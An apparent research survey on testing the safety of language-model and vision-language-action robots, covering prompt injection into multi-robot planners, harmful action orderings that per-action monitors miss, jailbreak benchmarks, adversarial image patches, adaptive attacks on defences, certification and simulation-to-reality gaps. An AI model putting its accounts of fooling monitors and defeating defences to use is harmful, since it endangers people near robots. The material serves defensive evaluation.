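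| | Text in observations | Text in instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions, average share completed | 63% | 57% |
| Two actions, runs that completed both | 4 to 8 of 15 | 2 to 8 of 15 |
| Four actions, average share completed | 15% | 45% |
| Four actions, runs that completed all four | 0 or 1 of 15 | 0 to 6 of 15 |

The robot therefore completed the whole chain in at most 7 of 30 runs, and possibly in none. Yet the study counts 19 of the 30 runs as achieving the attacker's goal, so that count must include runs in which the robot completed only part of the chain.

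The results suggest that a chain of dependent actions is harder to cause than two separate actions, at least when the text arrives through the observations. But the two goals differ in their objects as well as their number of steps, and the model may have been less likely to put a knife in a microwave than to break an egg even if both took the same number of steps.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference between the two routes to the system's design, in which text in the task instruction reaches the part that divides the job into subtasks, while text in the observations reaches only the part that picks the next action. But in a later test with two robots, the attacker's goal got from one robot's observations into the shared list of subtasks in three of five runs. The separation between the two parts is therefore incomplete and can't fully explain the difference.

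In a system with several robots, one robot can act on attack text that another received. LLaMAR normally puts all the robots' observations into one query. When the attacker's text was in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the harmful actions in all five runs, but the first robot never did when the text was in the second's observations. The study attributes this to the order of the query, because the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it gets to the second robot.

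When the first test was repeated, the count fell from five runs in five to three, which shows how uncertain results from such small samples are. Giving each robot its own query reduced the count to zero in five. Separate queries didn't protect the robot that received the text, and with a different text the second robot still took one harmful action in one of five runs.

In 13 of the 30 multi-robot runs under attack, the robots finished the user's task and also completed at least part of the attacker's goal. A monitor that checked only for task success would have passed all 13.

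### Harm that depends on the order of actions

A monitor that checks each action separately can also miss the harm. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Pouring bleach into a container can be part of cleaning, and moving a cup and serving coffee are ordinary tasks. The same actions would be much less dangerous if the robot served the coffee first and poured the bleach into the empty cup afterwards.

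When the robot is about to serve the coffee, a check that receives only that action has no information about what is in the cup. No threshold or list of banned actions can fix this, because the same action is safe with a clean cup and harmful with a contaminated one.

To catch such a plan, a check needs a record of earlier actions, a description of the starting scene, and a way to work out how each action changes the objects. In this example, it has to keep track of the bleach in the cup while the robot does other things. If several robots share the work, it needs a record of all their actions in order, since one could pour the bleach and another serve the coffee.

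A language model that is given the whole plan at once has the order of the actions but must keep track of the objects itself. Altaweel and colleagues tested this on plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They started with 750 harmless plans and created harmful versions by inserting behaviours from a set of 91. In the hardest versions, at least five harmless actions separated the inserted ones. All six language models they tested were right at least 90% of the time when they called a plan harmful. But three of them, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, missed many more harmful plans than the others. Model size didn't explain the difference.

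PROTEA, their own method, removes irrelevant objects from the description, then has a language model judge the plan one action at a time, using the history and the current state of the objects. If the model accepts an action, a second query updates the state. A step-by-step check can therefore catch harm that depends on the order of actions, provided it carries the history and the state forward. This takes up to two queries per action instead of one for the whole plan. It also depends on correct updates, because if one update omits the bleach, every later judgement starts from a wrong description.

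Such a check works only on robots that produce a plan in words. A typical VLA action, such as "move two centimetres left", contains no mention of a cup or bleach. A monitor would first have to work out what the robot had done from the camera images.

### Counting an attempt as a success

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a study of harmful requests to robots that use language models, illustrates how much the definition of success matters. In tests on the household planner ProgPrompt, the researchers count an attack as successful if the system doesn't reject the request and tries to carry it out in some way, even if the robot can't finish. They argue that future robots will be able to carry out more complex commands.

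Counting attempts is a reasonable way to test whether the language model refuses. A model that complies with a request to harm someone has a problem even if today's gripper is too clumsy to do it. But the score doesn't measure how often the robot would cause the harm, and the gap between the two can grow with the number of steps. In the knife-and-microwave test, if the 19 runs labelled as successful are those with at least one completed action, a rule that counts attempts would give a success rate of at least 63%, while a rule that requires all four actions would give at most 23%.

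Zhang and colleagues applied a stricter test to their physical arm, counting an attack as successful only if the arm carried out actions matching the harmful request. With 35 requests per attack, the average success rate was 68.6%, compared with 22.9% when they made the requests directly. These figures are better evidence about physical behaviour, though an action that matches a request may not cause the intended harm.

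A study could avoid the ambiguity by separately reporting how often the model accepted the request, how often the robot began a harmful action, and how often it completed the sequence. Nagaraja and colleagues partly do this by recording attempted and completed actions separately. For their two-action goal, these rates were almost equal, so the simulator rarely stopped an action once the model had chosen it.

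### Harmful instructions paired with harmless ones

A robot that refuses every instruction has a perfect record of refusing harmful ones but is useless, so *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs each harmful instruction with a harmless one for the same image. In one pair, the harmful instruction is to smash a water bottle against the counter, and the harmless one is to put it in a drawer. The benchmark has 90 images covering 18 categories of harm, plus 500 from existing datasets.

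The security rate $S$ is the share of harmful instructions that the model refuses, averaged over the attacks. The utility rate $U$ is the share of harmless instructions that it accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

A model that refuses everything has $S = 100\%$ and $U = 0$, so it scores zero. The table shows the results on the 90 images for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview, a Google model for robots, under four attacks. The two defences are a safety prompt from Google and RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan against safety rules.

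| Defence | Harmful refused | Harmless accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 93.3% | 67.2% |
| Safety prompt | 56.7% | 90.0% | 69.6% |
| RoboGuard | 65.0% | 100% | 78.8% |

A test with only harmful instructions would have shown a gain of about four points from the safety prompt. The paired test also shows that the model rejected three more of the 90 harmless instructions, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

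The choice of instructions and images also affects the measured success rate. Without a defence, one of BadRobot's attacks on this model had success rates from 29% to 99% across the six sets of images, so an attack's average depends heavily on which scenes the tester includes.

In RoboJailBench, the model receives one image and one instruction and must answer "okay" or "deny". No robot moves, so the benchmark's criterion for physical harm is even weaker than BadRobot's attempt rule. The test also can't include a case like the bleach in the cup, where the correct answer depends on what the robot did earlier. Yeke and colleagues propose adding a physics simulator that supplies new images as the scene changes.

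Such a test could also use pairs of plans. In Altaweel and colleagues' dataset, the harmful plans contain extra actions, often with objects unrelated to the task, so a judge might catch some of them by noticing detergent in a recipe. A harder pair would contain the same actions in two different orders, only one of which is harmful. To tell them apart, a check would have to track what each action did to the objects.

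## Why failing to find an attack proves little

A model that judges every pair of plans correctly may be secure, or the tester may have missed the plan that fools it. A robot that keeps working under attack raises the same doubt. The attack may have been a poor match for the policy, the search may have covered too few conditions, or there may have been too few runs to reveal a rare failure. For example, a badly matched attack can make flow-matching policies, a group of VLAs that includes π0 and π0.5, look more secure than they are.

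### Attacks that didn't fit the policy

OpenVLA picks each number in an action from a fixed list. A flow-matching policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and refines it in several steps, ten by default for π0, until the chunk is a usable movement:

$$A^{(j+1)} = A^{(j)} + \tfrac{1}{K}\, v\big(A^{(j)}, o\big)$$

$A^{(0)}$ is random noise, $o$ is the robot's input, $v$ is the direction of change that the network outputs, and $K$ is the number of steps. All $K$ steps happen within one query, before the robot moves.

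*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on LIBERO under 17 kinds of disturbance, including image noise, blur, new lighting, reworded instructions and errors added to the actions. π0 did best, ahead of OpenVLA by 27.9% and π0-FAST by 5.1%. But nearly all of these disturbances were random or fixed in advance, so the result mainly shows how well π0 tolerates accidental disturbances.

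Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, call the apparent robustness of such policies to attack "largely illusory". They pasted a patch over the gripper in the simulated wrist-camera image. Their method, DRIFT, tunes the patch to disturb the first refinement step, and the later steps carry the error forward. They compared it with UADA, which targets the finished action, and the method of Xu and colleagues, which targets the image encoder. They tuned every patch on images from the Spatial suite, tested it in 100 runs on each of the four suites, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

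The table shows the drop in success as a share of the normal success rate, and the action error as a share of the largest possible change. The action error is how far the patch moved the policy's output on the same image.

| | π0, success lost | π0, action error | π0.5, success lost | π0.5, action error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 3.7% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| UADA | 13.2% | 4.3% | 30.5% | 3.9% |
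| Image-encoder attack | 25.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DRIFT | 99.8% | 8.5% | 99.3% | 20.0% |

On π0, DRIFT caused about 1.6 times the action error of the image-encoder attack but cost the robot four times as many successes. In five example runs, the gripper closed within the first seven steps, long before it reached an object. (The patches covered about 2% of the image on π0 and 8% on π0.5, except that the image-encoder attack needed the larger size on both.)

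UADA's effect on π0.5 varied widely between patches. On the Spatial suite, its three patches removed 34.7% of successes on average, with a standard deviation of 46.2 points, which implies that one patch stopped nearly every run and the other two did almost nothing. A tester who tuned only one patch would probably have concluded that π0.5 resists UADA. This also qualifies Tae and Lee's explanation, since an attack on the finished action can evidently work, though not reliably.

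The size of the permitted change matters just as much. When Tae and Lee let the patch on π0 change each colour value by at most 5% of its range, it turned no more than 8.2% of successes into failures. At 10%, it turned 97% into failures. A test that used only the 5% limit would have made the policy look robust.

DRIFT requires access to the policy's parameters, and its patches transfer poorly between policies. Patches tuned on π0 removed 8.9% of π0.5's successes, and those tuned on π0.5 removed 24.7% of π0's. The random patch also did little damage, so Guo and colleagues' finding still holds for accidental disturbances.

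### A closer comparison on π0.5

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Flow-Matching Embodied Policies with Trajectory-Coupled Adversarial Perturbations*, compared two white-box attacks that differ in only one respect. Both change the whole image slightly and are tuned afresh at every query, with the same number of tuning steps. One tries to change the finished action. The other also tries to disturb the refinement steps that lead to it. The table shows the drop in success rate on one LIBERO-Spatial task, where 1 means that every run fails:

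| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | Finished action only | Refinement steps as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Targeting the refinement steps made a clear difference only at the smallest size. At the largest size, the simpler attack was enough, probably because it could adapt to each new image, whereas a UADA patch has to stay the same throughout.

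Random noise of the largest size caused no failures. A third optimised attack also caused none, because its built-in penalty on large changes kept it too weak. If the study had used only this attack, π0.5 would have looked perfectly robust, even though two other attacks of the same size made almost every run fail.

The gap between 0.17 and 0.38 is uncertain. It comes from eight seeds on one task, and on two other tasks neither attack caused a drop of more than 0.05 at this size. Pan and colleagues tested the change in the action for significance, but not the failures. They report three trials per seed, but their results for individual seeds come in steps of 0.2, which would require five trials.

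### An attacker who knows the defence

A defence can also look strong because nobody has tried to get around it. Tae and Lee compressed each image as a JPEG before the policy received it, which removes some of the fine detail that a patch relies on. At a medium quality setting, DRIFT's ASR fell to 2%. When they tuned a new patch with the compression included, the ASR rose to 28.7%. Compression still helped a lot, but it was far weaker than the first test suggested.

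This is why security researchers ask for adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and tunes the attack to beat it. Pan and colleagues point out that detectors that later failed such tests have repeatedly led to inflated claims of robustness. Even an adaptive test gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, because somebody may find a better attack.

*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) tests a detector against two adaptive attackers. The detector uses the joint sensors to work out where the arm should appear in the image, then compares this with where the policy's visual features suggest it is. Many patches create a large mismatch. One attacker tried to preserve the features associated with the arm, and the other tried to keep the mismatch small. Both attacks became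 less effective at disrupting the robot. This is encouraging because it suggests that evading the detector weakens an attack, although a third approach might avoid this.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested its defence only against patches made in advance. The defence looks for image regions where the policy's attention looks suspicious, then blurs them, greys them out or fills them in. It raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9% with UADA patches in view. An attacker who tuned a patch against the defence could probably lower that rate.

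Zhu and colleagues also report that the robot succeeded at least once on 95% of tasks, but it had six attempts at each. If every attempt had a 52.9% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in six would be about 99%. With neither an attack nor a defence, OpenVLA scored 85% on this measure, lower than the attacked robot, because it had only two attempts per task.

### Searching for many different failures

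Even a well-tuned attack explores only what the tester lets it change. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for scenes in which the robot fails, keeping the policy and the instruction fixed. They varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and some of the colours.

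A search that simply maximises the failure rate tends to return many versions of the same bad scene. Quality-diversity search keeps the worst example of each kind. Zhao and colleagues' method, Q-DEG, does this as follows:

1. Propose a batch of scenes, and adjust any in which the instruction no longer makes sense.
2. Run the policy four times in each scene.
3. Place the scene on a grid according to the policy's internal response to the first image.
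4. Reward scenes that fail more often than earlier ones in the same cell of the grid.
5. Use those rewards to choose the next batch.

Scenes in which all four runs fail earn no reward, because the task may be impossible there.

The team compared Q-DEG with two other methods on three VLAs, giving each method 3,200 runs. One of the other methods sampled random scenes close to the standard ones, and the other searched only for a high failure rate. Q-DEG produced the most varied scenes on all three policies. It found about as many usable failures as the failure-only search on π0-FAST and OpenVLA-OFT, and more on π0.5, the hardest policy to break. Random sampling found few failures on the two stronger policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5.

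Spreading the random scenes evenly over the whole permitted range didn't solve the problem. Of the roughly 800 scenes tried per policy, an average of 0 were usable for π0-FAST, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and 179 for π0.5. In most of these scenes the policies failed every time, so the zero doesn't mean that π0-FAST was robust.

With four runs per scene, some of the failures must be bad luck. π0.5 succeeds in 98.4% of runs in standard scenes, so the chance of at least one failure in four runs is about 6%, and 800 copies of the standard scenes would produce about 50 apparent failures. But most of Q-DEG's failures were real, because in scenes set aside for evaluation, π0.5 succeeded in only 38.0% of runs in Q-DEG's scenes, compared with 77.4% in the random ones.

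The choice of search also affects whether a repair seems to have worked. When the team retrained OpenVLA-OFT on its successful runs from the random scenes, the policy's success rate rose from 56.3% to 82.3% in new random scenes, but only from 47.2% to 50.8% in Q-DEG's scenes. A developer who retested only in random scenes would have thought the policy was much more robust.

### Reshaping the objects

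A tester can also vary an object's shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with objects that a robot handles well and looks for small changes of shape that make it fail. A vision-language model chooses points on the object to push or pull. A search then tries different displacements, tests each new shape in simulation, and further varies the shapes that cause the most failures. The search doesn't need the policy's parameters.

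On a grasping system and 22 household objects, shape changes found by the search reduced the success rate by 76.3% on average, relative to the original shapes. Moving the same points randomly reduced it by 65.1%. When the points were also chosen at random, the reductions were 68.4% with the search and 63.3% without it. Random sampling therefore achieved most of the effect. With π0.5, by contrast, random image noise caused no failures, while a tuned change of the same size caused failure almost every time. Random tests work well if failures are common among the conditions they cover, but a tester usually doesn't know in advance whether they are.

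Goel and colleagues also retrained policies for inserting a plug into a socket. On one harmful plug shape, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 87.8%. The test used the same shape as the training, so it doesn't show whether a new search would find another shape that defeats the retrained policy.

### What 50 runs without a failure can rule out

Suppose a robot completes all 50 of its test runs. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{50}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

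$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

A robot that does 100 jobs a day could therefore fail almost six times a day and still have a 5% chance of passing the test. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

When some runs fail, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible failure rates. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, it is

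$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a range from 0 to 0 when there are no failures, as if 50 runs could prove that the robot never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1%. (Its upper end is higher than 5.8% because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for error on each side.)

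With 40 runs per attack, Pan and colleagues' smallest attacks would have caused about 7 failures without the refinement steps and 15 with them. The Wilson intervals for the failure rates would be 9% to 32% and 24% to 53%. The intervals overlap, but the difference could still be real, especially as both attacks used the same seeds. The data don't support a precise claim that one attack is twice as strong as the other.

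### Random conditions and chosen ones

All these calculations assume that the tester draws the runs at random from the conditions that matter. If a deterministic policy starts 50 times from the same state, the tester has in effect done one run. LIBERO's saved starting states differ, but so little that 50 successes are almost no evidence that the policy would succeed with the bowl on the other side of the table.

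An attacker chooses the conditions rather than drawing them at random. Suppose the robot always fails in one layout in every 1,000. A tester who tries 50 random layouts has a 95% chance of missing all the bad ones. The 5.8% bound is still correct, since the average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who finds a bad layout and can recreate it will succeed every time.

Testing too few seeds can also miss a strong attack. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and it can determine the scene, the policy's starting noise or the patch that the tuning produces. Tae and Lee ran 1,200 episodes with UADA on π0.5, but with only three patches. More episodes would give a better estimate of how well those three work, but finding out how often the tuning produces a strong patch would require more patches. An attacker may not care about the average patch, since they can tune ten and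 use the best.

### Picking the best of many attempts

A tester can copy that strategy but has to measure the winning patch separately, in new runs. Suppose 20 patches have no effect on a robot that fails 10% of its runs anyway. The tester gives each patch 50 runs and reports the one with the most failures. Each patch is expected to have 5 failures, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one will have 9 or more. The tester would then report a failure rate of 18% or higher for a patch that does nothing. In 50 new runs, the same patch would average 10%.

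The tester should use one set of episodes to choose the attack and another to score it. Pan and colleagues chose the weight for the refinement steps on seeds 0 to 6 and tested on seeds 7 to 16. Zhao and colleagues likewise set aside a fifth of the scenes each search found. Puthumanaillam and colleagues did not separate episodes this way in their search for altered instructions.

Reporting only the best of many results can also make a defence look stronger than it is. A developer who tries 20 settings and picks the one with the fewest failures needs to test that setting on fresh runs too.

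### Average, worst case found and proven bound

Let $f(c)$ be the robot's failure rate under a condition $c$, such as a particular patch or layout, and let $C$ be the set of all conditions an attacker could create. A random test estimates the average of $f(c)$. An attack or a failure search finds one bad condition, so the true worst case is at least that bad. A certificate is a mathematical proof that sets a limit from the other side:

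$$\max_{c\,\in\,\text{tried}} f(c)\ \le\ \max_{c\,\in\,C} f(c)\ \le\ \text{proven bound}$$

For π0.5 and image changes of up to 3 out of 255, random noise added no failures, but the worst case found was a drop of 0.98. A failed search gives only a low lower bound on the worst-case drop. It doesn't show how far the true worst case is above that bound, and only a certificate can close the gap.

Many certificates cover a single output. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends one common method, randomised smoothing, to models that generate text or commands. The method adds random noise to the input many times and uses the most frequent answer, which an attacker can't change without altering the input by more than a known amount. For a robot, this can guarantee one command but not the sequence of commands that completes a task.

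*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains why adding up per-step guarantees works badly. If the guarantee fails at even one step, it no longer covers the rest of the episode, although that step may not have mattered. The paper therefore proves a bound on the episode's total score against an attacker who can respond to everything that has happened so far.

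For an episode that simply succeeds or fails, suppose the policy succeeds with probability $p$ when it receives random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total size of at most $B$, the policy still succeeds with a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the total size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If $p = 95\%$, the guarantee is 74% when $B = \sigma$ and 36% when $B = 2\sigma$.

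Kumar and colleagues tested this on two Atari games and two simple control tasks. On Pong and pole balancing, the guaranteed average score was higher than what an undefended program scored under a real attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also proves lower bounds on the total score of smoothed policies.

The numbers look much worse for a VLA. If every colour value in one 224-by-224 image changes by 1 out of 255, the whole change has a Euclidean norm of about 1.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. To guarantee 74% success against that single change, the tester would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, which would hide the picture. A run with 20 queries would need more than four times as much noise.

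### A certificate for a complete VLA run

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, certify complete runs against a different attacker, who can change one region of the image in any way but only up to a fixed size. Their method covers parts of the image with masks, arranged so that at least one mask hides any region of that size. At each query, it does the following:

1. Cover one part of the image and record the policy's action.
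2. Cover a second part as well, trying every mask in turn, and check whether the action stays roughly the same.
3. If it does for every second mask, execute the action from step 1. If not, start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, so an action that passes is close to one the policy would choose without the patch's influence. If every query in the run passes, Lu and colleagues certify the whole run. The proof holds even if the patch moves or the attacker knows the defence.

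The certificate covers only the robot's actions and doesn't guarantee that the robot completes the task. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues have to assume that any run whose actions stay this close to the patch-free ones will succeed. They state this assumption openly, but it's a strong one for tasks with contact, where small differences in movement can matter a lot.

The table shows their results on LIBERO with a patch in view, averaged over the four suites. A run counts as certified only if it also succeeds.

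| | Successful with the defence | Successful and certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% |

Lu and colleagues measured the right-hand column under particular attacks, so it isn't a guaranteed success rate. A different patch could make more queries fail the check, and the robot would then continue without a certificate. The proof establishes that a certified run stayed close to patch-free behaviour, but it doesn't limit how many runs an attacker can prevent from being certified.

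Lu and colleagues set the tolerance for "roughly the same" so that about half of ordinary runs similar to the calibration runs should pass. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's attacked runs passed, so the calibration runs probably differed from the test runs. In ten trials on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded six times with the defence, but only three of the ten runs were certified.

The method also takes a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings Lu and colleagues examine, a single decision takes at least 66 runs of the policy and can take more than 4,000. Larger patches need larger masks or more of them, and success and certification rates both fall as the permitted patch grows. The proof doesn't apply to slight changes across the whole image, like those in Pan and colleagues' attack, or to altered instructions.

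## How far simulated results carry over to physical robots

CertVLA certified a much smaller share of π0.5's runs on a real robot arm than in simulation. Nearly all the other results come from simulation alone and may not hold on physical robots.

### Why testers attack simulated robots

In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. They chose not to test on physical robots because their attack searches for movements that make the task fail, and nobody can limit the consequences of such movements in advance. The effects of a small change to the image might build up into a collision, a dropped object or a movement outside the safe workspace, none of which would hurt anyone in simulation. Simulations can also be reset exactly, which makes it easy to match attacked runs with unattacked ones. They are easy to run in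 large numbers too, so each of the main LIBERO results covers 800 runs.

But a simulator also pauses while the attack computes. This attack chooses a new disturbance at every query by trying altered images on the policy. On one of the models, that took 2.6 seconds per query with the smallest search and 28.7 seconds with the largest. During that time, a real arm would either stand still, which an operator might notice, or carry on without the attack. The code also collected a lot of statistics, so a version built for speed would be faster. Still, an attack that recomputes its disturbance at every query has to run in real time to work on a real robot, and a simulated success rate doesn't test that.

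Results can also vary widely between simulated benchmarks. The same attack lowered the three models' success rates by 53.4, 36.6 and 32.3 points on LIBERO, but by 7.7, 7.3 and 17.5 points on RoboTwin. The tasks and trained policies also differ, so the simulator may not be the cause. But with this much variation between two simulated benchmarks, neither set of figures is a good forecast for a physical arm.

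### How to measure agreement

To check a simulator, a tester runs the same policies on matching simulated and physical tasks and compares the success rates. Let $S_i$ be the simulated rate of policy $i$, $R_i$ its real rate, and $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ the averages over all policies. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

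It is 1 if the real rates rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and 0 if there is no such trend.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which comes from the SimplerEnv study, measures how badly a simulator could mislead someone who has to choose between policies. For each policy, find the other policies that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, and take the largest real gap to any of them. The MMRV is the average of these gaps over all $N$ policies:

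$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\ |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation and reality order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}]$$

Here is an invented example with three policies and three simulators:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 60% | 30% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 40% | 30% | 15% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Simulator 2 | 50% | 55% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.13 |
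| Simulator 3 | 80% | 40% | 45% | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Simulator 2 ranks B above A, although A is 20 points better in reality. The largest gaps are therefore 0.2 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C, which average 0.13. Simulator 3 also swaps two policies that it scores 5 points apart, but their real gap is 30 points, so its MMRV is higher.

Simulator 1 gets a perfect score on both measures even though it halves every success rate. That error doesn't matter for choosing the best policy, but an owner who wants to know how often an attack would work needs an accurate rate, and neither measure shows whether the rate is accurate.

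### Agreement depends on what changes

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with a real arm, using five policies and nine tasks. The changes were ordinary ones such as blur, new lighting, moved objects and reworded instructions. The table shows the Pearson correlation, followed by the MMRV:

| | VLA-Arena | SimplerEnv | REALM |
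|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.24 / 0.188 | 0.70 / 0.102 | 0.67 / 0.046 |
| Layout | 0.86 / 0.016 | 0.42 / 0.056 | 0.87 / 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.99 / 0.000 | 0.09 / 0.226 | 0.72 / 0.042 |
| New objects | 0.81 / 0.035 | not tested | 0.88 / 0.023 |

VLA-Arena is the most relevant of the three because it builds on LIBERO. It ranked all five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the image changed. If attacks behave like these ordinary changes, LIBERO results should be a better guide to physical robots for altered instructions than for patches. That assumption is very uncertain, and the evidence is thin because each real success rate comes from only about 45 runs, five for each task. With only five policies, a single swap can also noticeably change the ranking.

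Training policies in the simulator also affects how closely simulated results match real ones. Fine-tuning on ten REALM demonstrations per task improved the match. After fine-tuning on 20 per task, however, REALM predicted which changes do the most damage less accurately than it had with no fine-tuning. The researchers attribute this to overfitting in a simple simulated scene. Policies in attack studies usually train on LIBERO's 50 demonstrations per task, so some of the weaknesses found there may come from that training rather than from the policy's design.

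### Success carries over, safety violations don't

These comparisons cover only task success. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared safety violations, in runs without an attacker. In simulation, an automatic monitor checked every step against rules such as never toppling an object. On the physical robot, a Franka arm, the operator judged each run.

The comparison used two tasks. In Clutter, the robot takes an object from a crowded table without dropping or toppling anything. In Cabinet, it opens a drawer and keeps the drawer's path clear. Three policies attempted each task in a familiar scene and in changed ones, where the target had a new colour or the objects had moved. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene type had 30 simulated and 30 physical runs.

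Across the twelve, simulated and physical rates had a correlation of 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe success, meaning success without a violation. For violations, the correlation was 0.09. The table shows how many of the 30 runs broke a safety rule, first in simulation and then on the real arm:

| | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar scene | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
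| Clutter, changed scenes | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Cabinet, familiar scene | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Cabinet, changed scenes | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

Across all the published counts, the robots completed the task in 131 of 360 simulated runs and 134 of 360 physical ones, but they broke a rule in 46 simulated runs and 123 physical ones. In the changed Cabinet scenes, the policies' safety ranking in simulation was the reverse of their ranking on the real arm, with π0.5 safest in simulation and least safe on the arm.

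Clutter is the most worrying case. No policy broke a rule in any simulated run with clutter, and the full benchmark includes about 5,800 such runs. If those runs were independent, zero violations would imply an upper bound of roughly 0.05% on the violation rate. In the changed scenes on the real table, the rate was 59%. More simulated runs can't fix this mismatch, because they only make the estimate for the simulator more precise.

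Peng and colleagues don't establish why the simulated and physical results disagree. Real tableware may tip over more easily than simulated tableware. The operator may also have counted events that the monitor doesn't count, and the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. A better test would apply the same rule in both settings, for example by tracking the real objects with cameras.

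For attack studies, a simulated collision count is therefore weak evidence about physical collisions. If SABER's altered instructions more than double the number of violations on a suite, they clearly change what the simulated arm does, but this doesn't show that a real arm would hit things twice as often. Simulation can still show what kind of accident to look for. GR00T, for example, knocked over an object before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm.

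### Whether twelve comparisons are enough

If we treat the twelve combinations as independent, the 95% intervals for the correlations are roughly 0.70 to 0.97 for task success, 0.62 to 0.97 for safe success and −0.51 to 0.63 for violations. The data therefore support the claim that violations carry over less well than success. But simulated violations could still be useful, since the interval for violations includes a moderate correlation of 0.5.

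The true uncertainty is larger, because the twelve combinations share three policies, two tasks and one robot. The correlation is just 0.02 on the six Cabinet combinations alone, so the low overall figure does not come only from Clutter, where the simulated rate was always zero. The correlation for task success remains high within each task, at 0.87 for Clutter and 0.92 for Cabinet.

The correlation of 0.91 is also not enough to establish that simulation predicts how much an attack lowers task success on a physical robot. An attack's effect is the difference between two success rates for the same policy, and differences are harder to predict than the rates themselves. The closest comparison in this data is the switch from the familiar scene to the changed ones. Calculated from the counts, the correlation between the simulated and physical changes over six pairs is only 0.44 for task success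 and 0.81 for safe success. Both figures are very uncertain with so few pairs, but the lower one is a reason not to apply the 0.91 to an attack's effect.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real runs

A tester who can afford some physical runs can use them to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a method called SureSim. The tester runs the policy in many simulated scenes and in a small number of scenes both ways. If $f_i$ is the simulated score in scene $i$ and $Y_i$ the real one, a simple version of the estimate is

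$$\hat\mu = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{simulated only}} f_i}_{\text{many cheap runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{tested both ways}} (Y_i - f_i)}_{\text{correction}}$$

Suppose the policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In another 60 scenes, run both in simulation and on the physical robot, it succeeds 72% of the time in simulation and 60% of the time in reality. The correction is −12 points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 58%.

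The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid however bad the simulator is, though a bad simulator makes the interval wider. The simulation helps only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores have equal variance, their correlation must be above 0.5.

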